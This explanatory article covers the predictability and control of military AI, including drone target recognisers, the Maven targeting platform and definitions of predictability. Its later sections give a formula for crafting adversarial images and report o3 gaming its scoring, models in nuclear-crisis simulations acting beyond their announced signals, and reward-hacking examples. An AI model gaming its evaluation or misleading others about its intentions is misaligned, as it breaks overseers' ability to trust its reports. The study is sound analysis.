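# Controllability and unpredictability in military AI systems

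## How military AI is trained, used and commanded

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence and draft plans. Engineers wrote the older software as explicit rules, so anyone with the source code could read what it would do with a given input. Much of the newer software consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or from trial and error, so it cannot be looked up in the code.

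An officer who orders an attack is responsible for the result, whether a soldier, a hand-written program or a learned system picked the target. Armed forces want software that can act without constant supervision and still do what commanders intend. Problems arise when a system does something that neither its makers nor its users foresaw.

### Training, and what happens to a system afterwards

A small attack drone may carry a camera and a neural network that recognises targets in the picture. Each camera frame enters the network as a grid of numbers. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a few scores, such as 0.91 for "tank", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.02 for "nothing of interest". Even a network small enough for a drone has millions of weights, and no engineer chooses their values.

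Training sets them. Developers collect pictures and label each one with what it shows. A training program runs a picture through the network, compares the scores with the label, computes an error, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After many passes through the pictures, the scores match most of the labels. Some systems are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and learns from a reward score rather than labels. Either way, the weights largely determine how the finished system responds.

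Developers test the recogniser on pictures that they kept out of training, but these tests have limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes two difficulties in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Developers find it hard to know when training has gone far enough, and they can measure performance only against the test data they have, because nobody can supply every input that the system might receive.

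Militaries have little test data for AI systems. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) compares these data with those behind Waymo's self-driving cars, which include more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate. No comparable data exist for drones in an unfamiliar war zone. In 2024, the manager of a US Army project for supplying AI said the Army's data were "all over the place" and unlabeled.

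Once the recogniser is on the drone, its weights can either change or stay fixed. In a frozen system, they stay fixed during use. The drone may fly over snow, smoke or a kind of truck that was missing from the training pictures, and the recogniser's scores will vary with what the camera picks up, but it calculates them the same way from launch to impact.

Field learning, also called online learning, changes the weights during use. For example, if the drone's pilot rejects a box that the recogniser has drawn around a tractor, the software could adjust the weights immediately. The drone would then land with a slightly different recogniser from the one it took off with, and no one would have tested the new version. According to the ICRC, most civilian developers in 2019 stopped training before release because mixing learning with use led to more errors. As a warning, it cites a 2016 Microsoft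 chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon expressed extremist views.

Retraining changes the weights away from operations. The drone unit sends its footage to a workshop, where engineers label the tractors and plywood decoys that fooled the recogniser, retrain the network with the new pictures added, test it, and load the new weights onto the drones. The system can be frozen between retrainings, so the two arrangements are easy to combine. One file of weights may serve thousands of drones, in which case any improvement or mistake in it reaches all of them.

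### Three kinds of system

Rule-based autonomous weapons are the oldest systems discussed here. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does not need machine learning to do this. In the air defences that protect ships and bases, sensors detect an incoming object, and the program fires if the object's speed and path fall within set ranges. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 49 existing weapons that met this definition. They included systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles, and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they detect a target and then crash into it. Almost all of these weapons attacked objects rather than people, under real-time human supervision, and operators mostly switched on the autonomous mode for limited periods.

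Weapons with learned target recognition use a trained network instead of a hand-written test such as "is it this fast, on this path?" Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that regulators should treat these weapons separately from older autonomous weapons. They compare them with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals using simple tracking functions and behaves predictably. A trained network can fail in places that differ from its training data, and people cannot easily find out why it produced a given output.

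A weapon can use a learned recogniser without being autonomous. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish "last mile targeting", in which software takes over for a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost its connection to the operator, from systems that run a whole engagement alone. If a pilot picks a tank and the drone's software then holds it in view for the final approach, the drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because a person selected the target. Autonomous and non-autonomous weapons can use the same camera, recogniser and explosive, and the ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade alone might turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

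Decision-support systems give people information, targets or options but do not use force themselves. Armed forces have had them since the 1970s. Early systems used intricate decision trees, as Wood and colleagues recount, and developers have since moved from writing rules to training systems on data. The newest are built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans.

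Staff can in principle check whether a vehicle that the drone's recogniser labelled a tank was one, and retrain the recogniser if it was not. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, observes that this kind of check does not work for plans and forecasts of enemy intent. Nobody can know in advance whether they are right, and people may still disagree afterwards, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious pattern. This makes it harder to retrain a language model that produces them, since retraining needs some standard for what counts as a better answer.

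Real products mix these techniques. MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir, uses trained models to detect vehicles in satellite images and sends alerts when conditions that a user has written as plain rules are met. A single alert can therefore depend on both a readable rule and model weights that nobody can interpret.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

Learned recognition has spread to cheap weapons fastest in Ukraine. Startups there have fielded automatic target recognition and terminal guidance, which, if the radio link fails, keeps a drone heading for a target its pilot has already selected. One of them, The Fourth Law, supplies guidance modules at $300 per drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target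 from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. Small, cheap drones have limited computing power, and the best object-detection models that fit on them perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

It is harder to establish how many of these weapons choose their own targets. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems in the war still needed at least one human pilot. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported on December 5 that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using widely available parts such as a computer board that costs about $100. Russian forces struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that guide themselves. That strike is good evidence that autonomous guidance is in regular use, but a drone that steers itself to a place has not necessarily chosen what to hit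 there. The safest reading is that some deployed designs can select targets with full autonomy, but a pilot remains the norm.

The same brief cites a claim by the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin that Russia uses daytime attacks on cities to calibrate its optical guidance, judging the damage from videos that civilians post. If Luzghin is right, the raids are supplying data for the next version of the software. Both sides expect more autonomy. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

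In the United States, decision support has gone further than autonomous weapons. The main platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. It grew out of a project begun in 2017 that used computer vision, as the drone's recogniser does. Steckler reports figures from an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. According to the official, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

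Those figures measure throughput, not how many of the targets were correct. They are also well above the rate of actual strikes. Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Developers are adding software agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. One such tool is meant to offer commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

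Maven has already changed its language models once. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and after talks broke down it designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Maven had moved to other models by September 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael speaks for one side of the dispute, so his comments are weak evidence about quality. The episode shows how abruptly a system can change while people are using it. The platform kept its name, but changing supplier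 replaced all of the model's weights at once, whereas retraining would have adjusted them.

### Orders, limits, reports and the power to stop

Military command is the authority to set aims and limits for a force, together with responsibility for the result. Control is the means by which a commander conveys intentions to the force and learns what is happening. Soldiers usually speak of the two together as command and control.

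Suppose a battalion commander orders a drone unit to stop enemy vehicles from using a certain road before dawn. The order allows attacks only on military vehicles and forbids strikes beyond the river, near the clinic or after five o'clock. The unit reports what it has seen and struck, and the commander can call off the operation at any point. Many armies practise mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and the limits and leaves subordinates to work out the method. Commanders who work this way do not dictate every action, and did not before AI.

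A drone's recogniser cannot interpret orders, so someone has to translate them into settings: which classes of object count as targets, how high an object must score to be classed as one, where the boundary runs on the map, and when the drone must turn back. "Nothing beyond the river" is easy to set as a map boundary, but "military vehicles only" depends on the recogniser's weights, and a farmer's truck under a tarpaulin may score high enough to count as a target.

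Human supervision takes several forms. Under direct control, a person operates the machine throughout. Under shared control, a person handles some functions, typically choosing the target, while software handles others, such as flying. Under supervisory control, the machine does the task while a person watches, ready to step in. According to the ICRC, that person needs an up-to-date grasp of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of intervening, such as a permanent communication link. Lack of time alone can make supervision fail. Even rule-based air defences have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

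A drone's weak point is its radio link to the pilot. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, and a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is much less exposed to jamming. This is a large part of the military case for autonomy, but it means that the software tends to take over just when commanders can no longer receive reports or recall the drone. Another answer to jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control. Steckler notes that a growing number of drones use one.

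A decision-support system seems simpler to stop, because nothing happens until a person acts on its advice. An officer can decline a target that Maven proposes, but may not have the time or knowledge to judge it. Faster proposals leave less time for each one.

Sources disagree about whether unpredictable behaviour, meaning behaviour that the people in charge cannot well foresee, conflicts with command. The ICRC holds that predictability is essential to military command and control. Pfaff, writing for the US Army War College, notes that plans seldom survive contact with the enemy, and treats uncertainty as a normal condition that a well-designed staff of people and machines can manage. The disagreement is partly about how much of a subordinate's behaviour a commander ever foresees, and partly about whether a machine's unexpected behaviour resembles a subordinate's.

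If a military AI system's unpredictability conflicts with the need to control it, short lifespans and retraining may ease the conflict. A system that runs only briefly has less time to meet conditions that nobody planned for, and engineers who retrain it between uses can correct what went wrong. But "lifespan" can refer to a mission, a software version or a physical machine, and these can last for very different lengths of time. An attack drone may last for one twenty-minute flight, while the model weights it carries stay in service for months on thousands of other drones.

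## What it means for a system to be predictable

The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. An officer about to launch a drone may want to know how often its recogniser makes mistakes, which is a question of reliability, and what the drone will do tonight over a particular road, which is a question of predictability. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

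### Two recognisers with the same score

Suppose engineers test two image-recognition systems on the same 1,000 pictures, 50 of which show snow, and each system labels 950 correctly. The first system makes its 50 errors at random, so nothing about a picture indicates whether the system will mislabel it. The second system mislabels all 50 snow scenes and no others.

| Where the drone flies | Random-error recogniser | Snow-blind recogniser |
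|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the test | 95% correct | 95% correct |
| No snow | 95% correct | 100% correct |
| Only snow | 95% correct | 0% correct |

The two recognisers are equally reliable over the whole test, but a commander can reduce the second one's errors by keeping it out of snow, while no such order would reduce the first one's random errors. This advantage disappears if the commander has to fight in snow, where the random-error recogniser is far better, or if the testers pass on only the 95 percent figure, because then nobody in the drone unit knows to avoid snow.

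Even the 100 percent in the table is uncertain. After a run of 950 correct answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The engineers may also have misread the pattern. If the real cause is glare, a pale desert could produce the same errors. According to the ICRC, testers cannot know what share of the possible outputs they have covered.

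The reliability of ordinary weapons also depends on where they are used. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, points out that a rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert, so a single reliability score hides differences a soldier needs to know about. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Wood's example complicates this contrast, because rifle failures depend on context too. They are easier to anticipate because armies have long experience of what sand does to rifles, and much less of what makes neural networks fail.

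Wood goes further and holds that a system must be predictable to be called reliable. That is false if reliability is just a failure rate, as the random-error recogniser shows. Wood seems to use "reliable" to mean that a given user can rely on the system for a given task, which already involves some foresight. The ICRC's narrower meaning separates reliability from predictability and allows for predictable failures. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also uses the possibility of predictable failures to distinguish the terms.

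### Knowing the process and knowing the outcome

The ICRC also distinguishes between a narrow and a broad sense of predictability. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if people know the process it uses to carry out its task, and in the broad sense if they know the outcome of activating it in a particular circumstance.

A weapon's process can be predictable even when its outcome is not. An anti-personnel landmine has a simple mechanism that explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, and it may be highly reliable. But the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it or when, and the victim may be a farmer years later. The ICRC connects this kind of unpredictability with the severe harm to civilians that led states to prohibit these mines in 1997.

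Outcomes can also be easier to predict than the process that leads to them. The ICRC compares some learned systems to a drop of water landing on a mountain whose shape nobody knows. The drop will end up in the lake below, but nobody can predict its route. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a proof that people cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Someone who could do so could make the same decisions and would then be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. The argument does not rule out predicting the result. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can safely expect to lose. The argument also explains little about a drone's recogniser, which surprises people even though it is not smarter than they are.

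In war, how a system achieves its goal may matter as much as whether it does. An operator might correctly predict that a drone will hit a tank but fail to predict that its route will draw enemy fire onto a clinic. "Outcome" therefore has to cover everything the commander cares about.

The ICRC and Wood describe anti-radar weapons differently. The ICRC considers a loitering munition that attacks a known type of radar signal predictable in process but unpredictable in outcome, since the user does not know which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians are nearby. Wood discusses anti-radiation missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in view and generally cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If a user fires one where both are present, Wood says, the missile "predictably misbehaves" and the user is at fault. Both descriptions can be right, because foreseeing the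 outcome takes knowledge of the surroundings as well as of the weapon. Someone who understands the missile can work out what it will probably hit only if they have also mapped the transmitters in the area.

### Who has to foresee it, and when

Wendell Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told states discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. Predictability comes in degrees, which can in theory be expressed as probabilities. Wallach defined a weapon as predictable when it behaves as anticipated within the task limits of its design, "yielding the intended result". This definition makes success part of predictability, so if the designers of the snow-blind recogniser never excluded snow from its task, it counts as unpredictable there, even for a commander who knows that it will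 fail every time.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability by how well people can say what a system is going to do, whether or not it succeeds. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, was written for CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. On their account, people must be able to foresee both correct and incorrect outcomes when the system is deployed, and explaining them afterwards is not enough. Taddeo and colleagues also warn of results that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, a planning tool might propose stopping enemy vehicles by destroying a bridge that the commander needs the next day. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies their account to language models that advise commanders, which may be hard to anticipate even when they function as designed. It says that thorough evaluation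 can reduce the problem.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) puts more weight on the person doing the predicting. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) says AI should be both predictable and understandable, meaning that it should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of that work, adds that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. Wood gives the example of a dog whose behaviour is easy for its owner to predict but not for a stranger.

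Taken together, these accounts define predictability as how well a particular person can foresee what a particular system will do in a particular situation. An engineer, a pilot and a battalion commander may differ greatly in how well they can foresee what the same drone will do on the same night. A manufacturer therefore cannot give the drone a single predictability rating that applies to every user and situation.

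Operators' impressions of how predictable a system is can differ from their ability to predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 online workers interacted with a program that classified the sentiment of texts. The experiment varied how random the program was and whether it explained its outputs. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how accurately people predicted it. Extra randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. People who felt better able to predict the program still tended to be more accurate, while those who trusted it more tended to be less accurate. Online workers judging a text classifier are in a very different position from soldiers in combat, but the result favours testing operators directly by showing them new situations, asking what the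 system will do, and counting how often they are right.

### Predictability as a number

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this kind of test into a formal definition. It starts with a measure of whether things went well, which could be correctness, safety or something else. For the recogniser, let the result be 1 if a label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The next step is to fix which predictors to consider, and how much data, time and computing power they may use. A predictor could be a person, a separate program or the system's own estimate of its confidence. Each predictor gives a probability of success for every case. One way to score the forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the result. The system's unpredictability is the average score of the best predictor allowed:

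unpredictability = lowest average of (forecast probability − result)²

A score of zero means perfect foresight. For the random-error recogniser, the best possible forecast is 0.95 every time. That forecast is off by 0.05 in 95 percent of cases and by 0.95 in the other 5 percent, so the score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. For the snow-blind recogniser, the score depends on what the predictor knows. A predictor who knows that it fails in snow, and can see whether it is snowing, forecasts 0 in snow and 1 elsewhere and scores zero. A predictor who knows only the test result has to forecast 0.95 every time and scores 0.0475, the same as for the random-error recogniser.

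The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5 percent on average but differ in how predictable they are. Simple formulas give good forecasts for one system using only how winding the road is, for another using only fog, and for two more using both. The last two show no pattern that simple formulas can capture.

A related idea is the validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which the system does well enough on average and forecasts of its success are accurate enough. This is close to something a commander could use in an order. If a commander requires 99 percent of labels to be correct, the envelope of the recogniser that fails in snow covers all scenes without snow. The recogniser with random errors has no envelope, because no condition separates its good cases from its bad ones.

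If an image-recognition system has stopped learning and its calculations involve no randomness, it is perfectly predictable in principle, because anyone with a copy of the software and the exact camera image could compute its output. But an officer who has to predict its behaviour in advance doesn't yet have those images, and must rely on less detailed information such as weather, terrain and season.

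The definition also has limits as a guide for commanders. It covers predictions of how well a system will perform, which may not fully describe what the system will do. A commander who learns that a label will probably be wrong still does not know whether the recogniser will miss a tank or mistake an ambulance for one, unless the measure of success treats those errors differently. The best predictor the definition allows may also be much better than the tired officer who has to decide. Someone also has to define success, which is hard for the plans and forecasts that Pfaff discusses because people may never agree on whether they were good.

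Finally, a system that fails every time is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes balancing predictability against performance, with priority given to predictability. The snow example lends some support to that priority, because a commander operating in summer would prefer the recogniser that fails in snow even if its overall score were a few points lower.

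### A missile, a random process and a soldier

A ballistic missile is highly predictable. Once its engines stop, gravity and air resistance largely determine its path. The crew can calculate where it should land before firing, and tests show how widely the warheads scatter. But nobody can redirect or recall a missile of basic design after launch, so its controllability, meaning how far people can direct, correct and stop it in time to matter, is then close to zero. A remotely piloted drone over a busy town can be less predictable but more controllable. The pilot cannot foresee what the drone will encounter but can turn it away when something appears. Predictability and controllability are therefore separate properties, although predictability can partly make up for a lack of control.

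The missile also shows why predictability alone does not determine whether a weapon is acceptable. Wallach measures risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so a small chance of error matters far more with a ballistic missile than with a machine gun. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. They also note that hardware and software limit what a system can unexpectedly do. For example, an unarmed drone with a twenty-minute battery cannot bomb a city 200 kilometres away, however strangely it behaves.

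When a process is random but its odds are known, people can predict its results over many cases but not in a single case. In 1,000 new pictures from the same mix, the random-error recogniser will make about 50 errors, usually between 36 and 64. Knowing this is almost no help in predicting whether it will get the next picture wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on it, and more computing power would not help. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatory. They call uncertainty that comes from a lack of observations epistemic, and it shrinks as people learn more. An officer who does not yet know about the snow problem has epistemic uncertainty, which a better test report would remove.

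Whether it is enough to predict a system's overall behavior, rather than each outcome, depends on the harm a single error can do. Gunners shelling a trench cannot predict exactly where each shell will land. If only enemy combatants are in the trench and the shells stay within it, this may not matter much. Wood argues that the same may hold for an autonomous system confined to such a trench for a short time. If there is a clinic next to the trench, however, it matters where each strike lands. Spazian and colleagues describe a related problem about responsibility. People may be unable to anticipate a particular fault, but they know that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and this may be reason enough to expect harm.

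Armies rely on soldiers even though no officer can inspect the workings of a soldier's brain, which challenges the view that predictability requires knowing the process behind a behavior. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust has always come more from familiarity than from transparency. A military dog's handler learns to sense when the dog may misbehave without being able to explain why, and Wood thinks people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers too. Wood rejects some other writers' comparison of AI to child soldiers, partly because frightened children are less predictable than any weapon that armies could lawfully deploy.

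The weak point in this argument is the step from trusting something to being able to predict it. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners do not always predict their animals well, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. This agrees with Schuff and colleagues' findings about impressions of predictability. Familiarity also takes time with the same individual. What a sergeant learns about a soldier in a year of serving together will still be useful the next day, but new weights can make a year's experience with a recogniser partly obsolete overnight. And a soldier's mistakes are usually ones that another person can imagine making, whereas the ICRC warns that machines make mistakes that no human would. People can foresee a soldier's behaviour without understanding its mechanism, but it does not follow that they can foresee a machine's equally well.

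### Surprising the enemy without surprising one's own side

Commanders often want to be unpredictable to the enemy. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads, and the enemy can ambush only one each day. If the convoy always takes the northern road, the enemy will learn to wait there. If the convoy's planners toss a coin each morning to choose the road, the enemy will pick the right one half the time on average, however long it studies the convoy.

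The convoy's own commander can still know what to expect. Software usually produces "random" choices by calculation from a starting number, called a seed. A commander who has the seed can work out the whole month's roads in advance, while the choices look random to an enemy without it. Even without the seed, the commander knows that the convoy will take one of two acceptable roads. A system can therefore have the first kind of unpredictability without the second if the commander knows something the enemy does not, or leaves to chance only choices in which every option is acceptable.

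*FlyAI* (2024) notes that hackers have sometimes worked out how an AI system behaves by finding its seed, and proposes using a living fly's responses in the system's decisions instead. The paper treats less predictable AI as safer because outsiders find it harder to model. But with no seed to keep, the commander cannot predict the fly's responses either. In a weapon, this randomness would be acceptable only within limits the commander had already set. Drones often fall into enemy hands, and a simpler precaution for them is to load a new seed before each flight. An enemy who captures a drone then learns only the plan for a flight that is already over.

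Unplanned errors in a learned system offer no such advantage, because the enemy can look for them and may find them first. The enemy could then predict the system better than the side using it. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers made image-recognition software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and it expects deliberate tricks of this kind to be much more common in war. If an enemy captures a recogniser that fails in snow, it can test the software on thousands of pictures and then paint its vehicles white, while the commander who launched the drone still has only the 95 percent figure.

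Some measures that help a commander foresee what a drone will do can also help the enemy. If drones never strike beyond a certain river, enemy crews may notice and park their vehicles on the far side. Keeping such limits secret also causes problems, because neighbouring friendly units need to know where the drones will fly and what they may attack. Sharing the plan with more units makes a leak more likely.

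## Why learned systems surprise the people who use them

A commander can plan around a recogniser that fails in snow only if someone has already discovered that failure. Such failures are hard to discover in learned systems for several reasons. A system may meet conditions that its training data did not cover, and an enemy may create such conditions on purpose. Training may have rewarded something other than what the designers wanted. A language model may give different answers to the same question. Systems that behave acceptably on their own may also cause problems when they interact.

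### Conditions outside the training data

Training fits a function to examples. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with the curve y = x² and a program given only eleven slightly inaccurate points from it. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one well. Across a wide gap between two points, the data don't constrain the fitted curve, and a flexible function such as a deep neural network could deviate far from the true curve. The program still returns a number there, with no sign that it is a guess.

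Similarly, a drone's recogniser can give a high score to an unfamiliar object. Its scores for "tank", "truck" and "nothing of interest" add up to 1. If the camera picks up a combine harvester, the network still has to divide the whole score among those three labels, and "tank" may get 0.9 of it. A high score means that the picture resembles the tanks in the training data more than it resembles the alternatives, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

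Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston. It might not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. The drop in accuracy can be large. In 2019, researchers at MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places. Leading image-recognition systems scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, the standard test set.

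Field trials can hide the problem or add to it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested and tuned only in temperate Europe. The tuning improves the weapon's performance in Europe but may worsen it in a jungle that the original training covered. Its engineers would not notice the decline because they do not test it in the jungle.

*Known Unknowns*, a 2021 UNIDIR report, warns that battlefield data will cause failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Individual failures are harder to anticipate than types of failure. An army that buys vehicle-recognition software trained on summer pictures can expect failures in winter, even if it cannot predict which vehicles the software will miss.

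Language models train on so much text that outsiders can rarely tell what it leaves out, but good behaviour in one setting may still not carry over to another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. Payne scored the actions on a scale that the models could not see, where 125 marks nuclear threats and alerts, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

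Nine of the games had no stated deadline and twelve had one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most extreme action in each game had a median score of 175, and the model lost every match against the other two. With a deadline, the median was 900 and it won 75 percent of those matches. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it cautious. The number of games is small, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other differences between the scenarios.

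The language of a prompt can change a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a board-game scenario in which a nuclear-armed country could destroy a defenceless rival, and ran each version 30 times. When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When the nuclear-armed country was already winning, the model launched in 40 percent of the English runs. Telling it to reason in English, although the prompt was already in English, raised this to 93 percent.

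Five of the nine models launched in nearly every run, whatever the language. The prompt included an instruction to win and made launching the winning move, so these rates are poor evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis. The differences between versions are more informative, because a staff that tested its adviser with one wording in one language could have badly misjudged how it behaves.

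### Conditions that an enemy creates

Weather and terrain do not look for a system's weaknesses, but an enemy does. Training, as described earlier, adjusts a network's weights to make its error on a picture smaller. An attacker with a copy of the network can leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to make the error larger:

new pixel = old pixel + step size × slope of the error with respect to that pixel

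After a few repetitions, the network may give the wrong label with high confidence to a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Attackers without a copy of the network can often work out the changes on a different one, because many such changes work on both. Altering a real object is harder, since the paint or stickers have to work from many distances and angles. But in the 2018 stop-sign experiment mentioned earlier, stickers made the software misclassify the sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85 percent of video frames taken from a moving car.

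A high test score gives little protection against this, because the enemy chooses what the drone sees. A recogniser that is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary vehicles could be wrong nearly every time on vehicles the enemy has prepared to fool it.

An enemy can also mislead a system that forecasts behaviour by setting up a pattern and then breaking it. This happened repeatedly in Payne's games. Claude's actions low on the scale matched its public signals 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its actions in the middle of the scale went further than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of its earlier moves but failed to adapt.

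In another game, GPT-5.2's threats had gone further than its actions. Gemini noted this and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise. Either way, the forecast failed because Gemini relied on a pattern of behavior that GPT-5.2 itself had created.

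### Rewards that stand in for the goal

Designers who train a system by reinforcement learning have to express what they want as a reward that a computer can measure, and that measure may leave out part of what they want. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

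Newer models find ways around their scoring too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks in which it could read the scoring program. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was under 1 percent. Similarly, a surveillance drone rewarded for the number of vehicles it reports could raise its score by reporting the same convoy several times from different angles.

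The same kind of search also finds good ideas that people have missed. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, faced Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Expert commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The move was pivotal, and AlphaGo won. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) uses this move to argue that the most valuable military advice from AI may be the advice that commanders find hardest to understand. It also cites AlphaStar, a program whose strategies in the video game StarCraft II struck top players as "unimaginably unusual".

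Go is an unusually favourable case, however. Its rules are complete and the reward for winning is exactly what the designers wanted, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Neither condition is guaranteed in war. The AlphaDogfight trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2020, fall somewhere between Go and war. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated gun fights. It relied heavily on firing head-on as the two aircraft closed, a tactic that human pilots may not practise because the aircraft could collide.

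The program had found a real weakness in the way people fight. But it also received its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real aircraft does, and a simulated collision endangers no pilot. An observer could not tell from the results alone how much of the tactic would work in real flight. To decide whether a surprising tactic is a real discovery or only exploits a flaw in the simulation or its reward, someone has to compare both with the real task.

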